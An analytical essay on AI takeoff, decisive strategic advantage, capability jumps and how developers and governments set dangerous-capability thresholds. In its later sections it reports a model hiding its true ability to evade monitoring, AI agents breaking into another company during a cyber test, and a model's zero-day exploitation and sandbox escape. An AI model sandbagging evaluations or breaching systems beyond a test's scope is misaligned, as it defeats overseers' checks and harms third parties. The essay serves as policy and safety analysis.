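A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete domination. Many people think this would require a sudden jump by a single project. They reason that if progress is gradual and shared among many projects, the leader will always have rivals slightly behind it that can form coalitions against it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also thought that a slow transition to advanced AI could give competitors time to catch up.

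In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that gradual AI progress might not prevent one actor from gaining a decisive advantage. For the sake of argument, he accepted AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the transition to advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. He also pointed to warships and aircraft that could defeat whole fleets of older ones.

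If progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of three years to about four months is equivalent to a 30-year lead at the normal pace. A project could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones, even if it made fewer discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. He noted that even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its first bomb. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate at 30% or more.

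The historical claims are guesses about wars that could not have happened, and Kokotajlo said he was not a historian. He also described a leader whose advantage narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were ten to a hundred times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only five to 50 years, and the low end is far short of the 30 years he thought necessary.

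He found the more serious mistake himself a few months later and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival gains 90 ideas a year, so the rival is one year behind. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 900 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas give the leader a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader now needs 900 secret ideas.

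Kokotajlo compared two such projects to identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, that research acts like a wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

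He concluded that his original argument was wrong, because keeping a three-year lead throughout the transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. In the comments, he described a "strong automatic force" that makes a decisive advantage unlikely when progress is widely distributed. But he still believed a lead of four months to three years would be enough for a decisive advantage if a project could keep it. He thought a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably do so. He still guessed, without much confidence, that a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in the past.

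One commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky". This concession is important because a lead in ideas can keep growing while the lead in time shrinks. Another commenter distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. Faster progress everywhere would make a tall advantage shorter-lived, but the leader only needs it to last long enough to use it. The "strong automatic force" therefore works better against a leader that is somewhat ahead at everything than against one that has crossed a consequence threshold its rivals haven't reached.

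### How long leads last

Leads among recent language models have been short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest score for 352 days. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

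Those figures somewhat exaggerate how often the lead changed hands. Epoch AI treated any higher score as a new leader, even when the difference was within the margin of error. It also counted models rather than companies, though a rival trying to catch OpenAI would have cared about how long the company led. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's own o1 overtook it, so the company led for 194 days in a row.

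Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggest how long a capability stays exclusive. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. Requiring the open model to have the higher score instead gave a lag of six months. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate for 2023 to October 2025 put the lag at three months, so open models don't seem to have been closing the gap.

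The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but cautions that people often run private tests through outside hosting firms, which may degrade the open models and exaggerate the gap.

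In computer security, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open model it had tested by mid-2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Its earlier estimate was six to ten months. A newer estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, is six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

A rival can also catch up by theft. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the race to superintelligence, places the leading company's competitors three to nine months behind it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, China then steals the parameters of the leading American system and stays almost level. After such a theft, both sides have equally capable models, so throughput rather than capability may decide the contest.

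A four-month lead is at the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, and by his reasoning it would be enough only if progress were about a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. But a leader might not need a broad advantage. Four months is plenty of time if its system can break into a rival's laboratory in a day and sabotage the rival's next model. If the leader instead has to design new weapons, build factories for them and train soldiers to use them, the rival will probably catch up before the first weapons arrive.

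## Whether AI capabilities have arrived in jumps

The value of a four-month lead depends partly on whether AI capabilities arrive in jumps. If an important one does, the rival may have no version of it for those four months.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for evidence about AI, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, before an invention raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The size of a jump therefore depends on the earlier rate of progress. If the measure had already been rising by 40 units a year, the same gain would have matched the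 trend.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a 2007 advance by chess programs, worth a little over five years of progress. This is probably the same advance that the group's later analysis, using a slightly different measure, dated to 2008 and put at four years. Both analyses use ratings from a Swedish association, which at around that time moved some programs to a faster computer with more memory, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Rating lists that kept their old hardware also jumped, but by less, and AI Impacts attributes part of the Swedish jump to the new machine, so some of the sudden gain in chess skill came from a gain in speed.

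*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. Many of the trends were too patchy to be sure what would otherwise have come next, so the paper separated out the clear breaks from a well-established trend. Ten such events, including the first nuclear weapons, each equalled more than a century of progress, and about a third of the trends contained at least one.

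Those figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain one. A separate online survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumed, for comparison, that a third of those were both large and clear, which would make the rate 8%. Besides chess, AI Impacts covered only one AI trend, in image recognition, which also had no jump of ten years.

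Whether a jump appears also depends on what people measure. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a letter. For a short message, AI Impacts rates that as roughly 2,000 years of progress. For a message of more than about 1,400 words, a ship was still quicker because the cable sent words so slowly.

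### When speed suddenly starts to count

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. Planes then got faster every few years, but ships kept the record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly the 1,600 or so miles without stopping. In 1919 Alcock and Brown did it in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that their flight equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean.

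Given when they arrived, long-range missiles were bound to cause a jump in how fast a weapon could cross an ocean. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to reach about 7,000 knots to make the crossing, which is far faster than any plane. The first missile able to do so cut the time for a weapon to get from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

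AI systems can resemble those early planes. Language models already write much faster than people, but that speed helps little on a task they can't do dependably. When a model becomes good enough, its users get all of that speed at once. AI Impacts considers a related argument about uneven skills, that by the time driverless cars are safe enough for the road, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. It replies that people usually use a machine's strengths before the machine can do the whole job, as drivers do with navigation, but concedes that this fails for speed, since a driver can't use a computer's quick reactions and still do the steering. In cases like these, the jump comes when the system becomes capable enough, and its size depends on how fast the system has already become.

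### Is AI more likely to jump than other technologies?

AI Impacts found no convincing reason to expect a large jump in capabilities around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It considers the question open, and some of its replies to the arguments for a jump are stronger than others.

One argument is that the mass copying Karnofsky described would be a leap in the world's total intelligence. AI Impacts replies that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces a slightly worse one on each. Copying can enlarge a jump that has another cause, but it is hard to see how copying could start one. This is a good reply, and it applies equally to extra throughput in a contest.

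Others suspect that intelligence depends on a single simple insight, which somebody will find all at once. AI Impacts responds that people have discovered many simple things and jumps are still rare. It responds similarly to the idea that AI will speed up its own improvement, arguing that feedback loops are common but very few run fast enough to dominate the world. Both replies are based on what usually happens, so good evidence about AI itself could overturn them.

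The argument from payoffs is the closest to a consequence threshold. Boats may improve steadily until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts counters with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Gunmakers whose bullets travel at 100 metres a second would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would cost so much more. Nuclear weapons may be a real example. They represented some 7,000 years of progress in energy per kilogram, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

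This works for buyers, who care about the price, but much less well for an enemy, who suffers the same damage however much the weapon cost. It also assumes that people can foresee the threshold and know how to spend money to reach it.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The dispute about jumps in language models has mostly been over what happens as developers make the models larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. One of its examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

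Wei and colleagues also report that even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without that change.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a test consists of sums with ten-digit answers, and each model in a series gets about ten percentage points more of the digits right than the last. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power. The same calculation applies to a chain of steps in a break-in.

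| Digits right | Wrong digits per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Counting the wrong digits in each model's sums shows steady improvement, while counting only perfect answers shows scores of almost zero for the first three models and then a steep climb. The weakest model gets about one sum in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 sums and seem to lack the ability altogether.

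GPT-3's arithmetic outputs, for example, showed smooth improvement when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored them to give credit for partly correct answers. When they used a much larger set of sums, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

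Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that scoring methods explain the jumps. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models assigned higher probabilities to the right answers well before their scores rose. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long string of digits right. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought the critique had not fully ruled out emergence.

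In a contest, all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since one wrong step can ruin a break-in. The critique is more useful for early warning, because a defender who tracks how close a rival's system comes to succeeding may see a threat coming while its success rate is still near zero.

### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Some jumps still appear when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Scores on two large sets of exam questions stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain point and then rose. The paper found the same pattern when it scored the probability that a model gave to the right choice, which can change gradually.

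Smooth progress may not be the norm on individual tasks. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), performance improved smoothly and predictably as models grew on only 18 of 46 tasks. On some of the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, but on others it got worse, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Luck in training may explain some of the apparent jumps in capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of each size from hundreds of random starting points. The models practised addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly, and the groups remained distinct under continuous scoring. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but anyone who trained just one model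 of each size could see a sudden jump when a run happened to land in the better group. No run succeeded below a minimum size, but that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar randomness in when abilities appear during training. The study covered ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different points in different runs. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and some smaller ones never did. The jump coincided with the model learning which parts of the earlier text to attend to. When the researchers transferred those attention patterns to a copy of the model saved just before the jump, the copy immediately gained most of the ability.

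If leading models behave like this, two developers who spend the same amount on training could differ in an important ability by chance, and a cheaper model might occasionally have one that a more expensive model lacks. But both experiments used simple tasks and models far smaller than today's leading ones, and nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times to check.

Recent overviews take a middle position. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), scoring or the mixing of different tasks partly explains many reported jumps, while others reflect real transitions. The review of earlier work in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that careful scoring reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. It adds that models with equal loss on the same training data have equal abilities, even when nobody can predict those abilities.

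The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a different kind of jump. Models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as the models grew. The models already had part of this ability, and users found a way to bring it out. According to the report, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

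*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) treats the overall trend as "steady rather than sudden" and concludes that institutions can plan for it. That conclusion is reasonable for an institution preparing for better AI in general, but less helpful to one that needs to know when a particular ability will arrive.

### A smooth index and a steep test

Measures that combine many tasks have risen fairly evenly. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI put the pace since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. The 17-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months, so Astra was at most a couple of months ahead of the trend.

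However, almost no gain on this index would count as a jump by AI Impacts' criterion. The index rises 15 points a year, so a ten-year discontinuity would require one model to gain 150 points. The entire rise from GPT-4 to Astra was only 41 points.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months for METR's stricter horizon, which requires 80% success.

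METR warns against relying too heavily on the newest figures. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which reduced recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A 20-hour horizon might now be hard to distinguish from a 200-hour one, so a large jump might not show up on the chart.

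Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen much more abruptly. This test consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, like small video games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. At its trend rate, Epoch AI's index would have risen only about seven points over those months.

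Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different developers. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. The extra 37 points were therefore not progress over time, but they could still matter in a contest, because a rival who stole the model without the better harness would have a much weaker puzzle-solver.

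An index of AI capabilities can rise smoothly even when scores on the individual tests in it jump. If an index averages 50 tests, and each month the score on a different test jumps from 0% to 100%, the index rises by two points a month for just over four years. Scores on a single test are more likely to jump if its tasks are all about equally hard, since a steadily improving model will start to succeed at most of them at around the same time. Test designers add to this effect by choosing tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test often start near zero.

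### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the choice of measure

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually or abruptly. Christiano expects fast but continuous change that shows up in the economy, and has predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His reasoning resembles AI Impacts' gun example. He argues that before anyone builds AI that is excellent at improving itself, somebody will build AI that is mediocre at it, and people will already be using that weaker AI. Yudkowsky thinks the most important ability could cross a threshold before there is much warning in economic figures.

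People can disagree even about past events, because the same event can look smooth or sudden. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. DeepMind's internal ratings of successive versions might form a smooth line, but most outsiders saw a machine reach the top very quickly. One critic of Christiano's view cited this example to argue that somebody can always find a smooth measure afterwards, but that doing so doesn't help anyone predict the next surprise.

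That complaint is fair, but people can just as easily pick a measure that jumped. It is better to judge a measure by whether it tracks the outcome people care about and whether they were following it beforehand. World output is a sensible measure for a decades-long rivalry between economies. A state that fears a break-in next month needs to know whether its rival's system can find one particular kind of flaw. Neither world output nor the Epoch Capabilities Index can show this, and the rival's public models may not either if the rival keeps its best system private.

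## How developers and governments define and test thresholds

Developers need to know whether their own models can do particular dangerous things, as states need to know this about a rival's models. Several developers have promised to take precautions if their models reach certain levels of ability. These levels are policy thresholds, and developers try to set them at consequence thresholds, where slightly more ability would make much greater harm possible. Some thresholds concern new abilities, and others concern doing familiar things more cheaply or on a larger scale.

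### What the thresholds name

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

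For cybersecurity, these levels roughly match the distinction between throughput and reach. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It needn't do anything that human hackers can't, because the harm can come from the number of attacks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction is also Critical.

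The company's explanations blur this distinction. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. That description doesn't mention scale, and its first half closely resembles the definition of Critical. The main remaining difference is that a Critical model can do this to many systems without human help.

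Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reached the first level for cyber assistance if it could reduce the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. In the September 2025 version, a model instead reaches the level if it gives enough help with such attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

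| Threshold | What the model can do | Speed, cost or scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations | Scale is central |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carry out new kinds of attack, without human help | Scale enters through "many" |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Help novices create known threats | None stated |
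| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help experts create highly dangerous new threats, or complete the whole process without people | None stated |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons | None beyond the scale of harm |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Take the place of world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons | None stated |
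| Google DeepMind, cyber, 2025 versions | Help significantly with high-impact attacks | A tenfold cost reduction, later replaced by severe-scale harm |

None of these thresholds includes how fast the model works. OpenAI does include the speed of progress in its threshold for AI that improves itself, where one sign of the Critical level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, but a danger can count as new if people could previously have caused it only at greater cost or on a smaller scale.

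Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version described a model that assists moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the newer one requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it could matter for models that mainly save time. A model that let an expert team finish five years' work in six months, but supplied no expertise the team lacked, would plausibly meet the old description but not the new one.

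The precautions become stricter at higher levels. At High, OpenAI requires stronger security. Models that reach High in weapons or cyber capabilities also need safeguards against misuse before outside release, and those that reach High in cyber need safeguards against their own unauthorised actions before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Before general release, Google DeepMind reviews a written case that its safeguards are adequate. It also tightens security around the model's parameters.

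*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes "if-then" commitments, which require corresponding safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold. For weapons-related risks, Anthropic planned in 2024 to vet users who needed looser restrictions, screen requests and answers in real time, search past conversations for threats and respond quickly when somebody bypassed the protections.

### From automated tests to expert attacks

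Developers usually begin with automated tests because they can easily repeat them on every model. OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. One automated test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and find hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI linked the recent gains partly to models working longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

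To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, at its strongest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better methods. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had not let the model make several attempts and keep the best one, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026). An attacker with a fast or cheap model could make those extra attempts, so a test without them can miss an advantage that comes from speed.

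A model might also deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could hide its true ability without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes this or a cautious assumption about the model's maximum ability.

Experts can try things that an automated test leaves out. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, which runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and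 operating system. Astra escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

OpenAI also noted that Astra used far fewer tokens than Sol on the newer flaws. Token use isn't part of the definition of Critical, but it affects how many attacks an operator can attempt in a day. The browser and operating system work is stronger evidence of the ability described in that definition, because it involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software.

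### Does the model help a person?

For biological weapons, a model's answers on a written test may be weak evidence of whether it helps anyone in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The researchers registered their plan in advance and ran the trial from June to August 2025.

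Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. That is about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to show much about whether the models helped. When the researchers pooled results across individual tasks, they estimated that people with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a drop in success of about a quarter and an increase to more than double.

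The trial is good evidence that models available in mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't show that later models are safe. Its models were at least six months old when the study came out, and a leading model usually keeps its lead for only weeks. People may also have become better at using models since the trial. A strongly positive result would have stayed informative for longer, because a newer model is unlikely to be less helpful unless its developer has restricted it. Because the trial tested novices, it is much more relevant to CB-1 and OpenAI's High level than to thresholds about experts and novel weapons.

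At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. It considers how reliable each test is and doesn't decide on scores alone. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more expert work. The company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight.

OpenAI's rules for repeating this process focus on capability. They cover new frontier models, smaller models with unexpectedly large gains, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to retrain it or download its parameters. OpenAI doesn't list a large increase in speed among its examples, though it might count as a major change.

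### Why "cannot rule out" differs from "reached"

When a developer says it can't rule out a capability, it means the evidence leaves a serious possibility open, whereas saying that a model has reached a threshold is a claim to have positive evidence. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold. An automated test flags 95% of models over the threshold but also 30% of those below it. If the test flags this model, the chance rises to 44%. That is high enough to justify precautions, though the model is still more likely to be below the threshold.

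Suppose experts then run a much harder test, which 80% of models that have reached the threshold pass and only 2% of other models pass. If the model passes that too, the chance that it has reached the threshold rises to 97%, provided errors on the two tests are independent. The developer could then reasonably say that the model had reached the threshold.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In the system card, a safety report published with a new model, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. A week later, OpenAI judged that the faster Codex-Spark had no plausible chance of reaching High, so the slower model got the stricter treatment.

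GPT-6 Astra went through both stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, based on expert opinion and several days of tests (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It began releasing the model two days later, with restrictions on its most advanced cyber abilities.

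OpenAI therefore began taking precautions 25 days before it concluded that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that conclusion, people inside the company would have continued to develop and use Astra under weaker controls. OpenAI had originally promised to halt development, but it stopped only the work that failed its new security rules and continued the work that met them.

OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the threshold itself, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the evidence about Astra and an earlier incident as reasons for tightening controls. In that incident, which happened before the August announcement, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging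 Face during a cyber test.

The precautions also reduced throughput. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitored. With a fixed number of chips, a developer could therefore do about a sixth less ordinary work. A rival that crosses the same threshold without monitoring keeps that capacity.

As its models improve, Anthropic has found it harder to rule out that they have crossed its capability thresholds. An older version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, but admitted that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable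 than Opus 4.5, even if the model hadn't crossed the threshold. *CB Threat Models* records that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely" crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, rather than only that Anthropic couldn't rule this out.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Governments can avoid some of these judgements by regulating models according to the computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test and secure the model, reduce any large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can impose the same duties on developers of models below the threshold.

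A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, it uses slightly more than 10²⁵, and the presumption applies. A compute threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and deliberate underperformance on a test doesn't change it.

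The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, wants much stricter limits. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes an international agreement proposed by MIRI's governance team. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require declaration, approval and oversight above 10²². It would also prohibit additional training of an existing model using more than 10²³ operations. The European law lets developers exceed its threshold if they take on new duties, while MIRI's proposal would ban training runs above a tenth of that threshold.

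The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that a model may become more capable after training if people give it more inference compute. A government could then approve a model based on its training compute, and users could later get much more ability from it. Ruiloba Portilla considers the worry that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

His data suggest that this would be difficult. Extra tokens bring smaller and smaller gains, and scores eventually stop rising. Models with more training compute also score higher at every token budget, so inference can replace some training but not an unlimited amount. On most of the tests, though, the number of tokens at which scores stop rising has increased, which could weaken training limits over time. The comparison also partly involves different models, whose developers may have improved their methods as well as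 increasing training compute, so it can't isolate the effect of compute.

Ord's other concern is that a developer could have a model reason at length to produce high-quality examples, then use them to train a better model of similar size. Ruiloba Portilla finds this harder to dismiss. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on one set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year, and the same trend would make training examples cheaper. He can't observe whether developers have trained better models this way. The preamble to the EU's law counts computation for producing artificial training data towards the total, so a model trained this way wouldn't automatically escape the European threshold. But the law doesn't count the computation from users running the finished model.

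A training limit also doesn't restrict how many copies of a permitted model somebody can run. If two developers train identical models just below the limit, and one runs its model on ten thousand chips while the other uses a million, both comply but their throughput is very different.

### Are fixed thresholds too blunt?

Fixed thresholds impose a sharp line on risks that often grow gradually. They can also overlook a system whose danger comes from repetition. Suppose one system succeeds in 2% of its attempted break-ins and makes 1,000 attempts a day, while another succeeds in half but makes only 20 attempts. The weaker system breaks in 20 times a day and the stronger one ten times. Yet the weaker system would almost never pass a test of break-in ability that requires two successes in five attempts at each task. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts enabling large-scale attacks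 as a cyber risk, but a success rate per attempt can't measure that scale.

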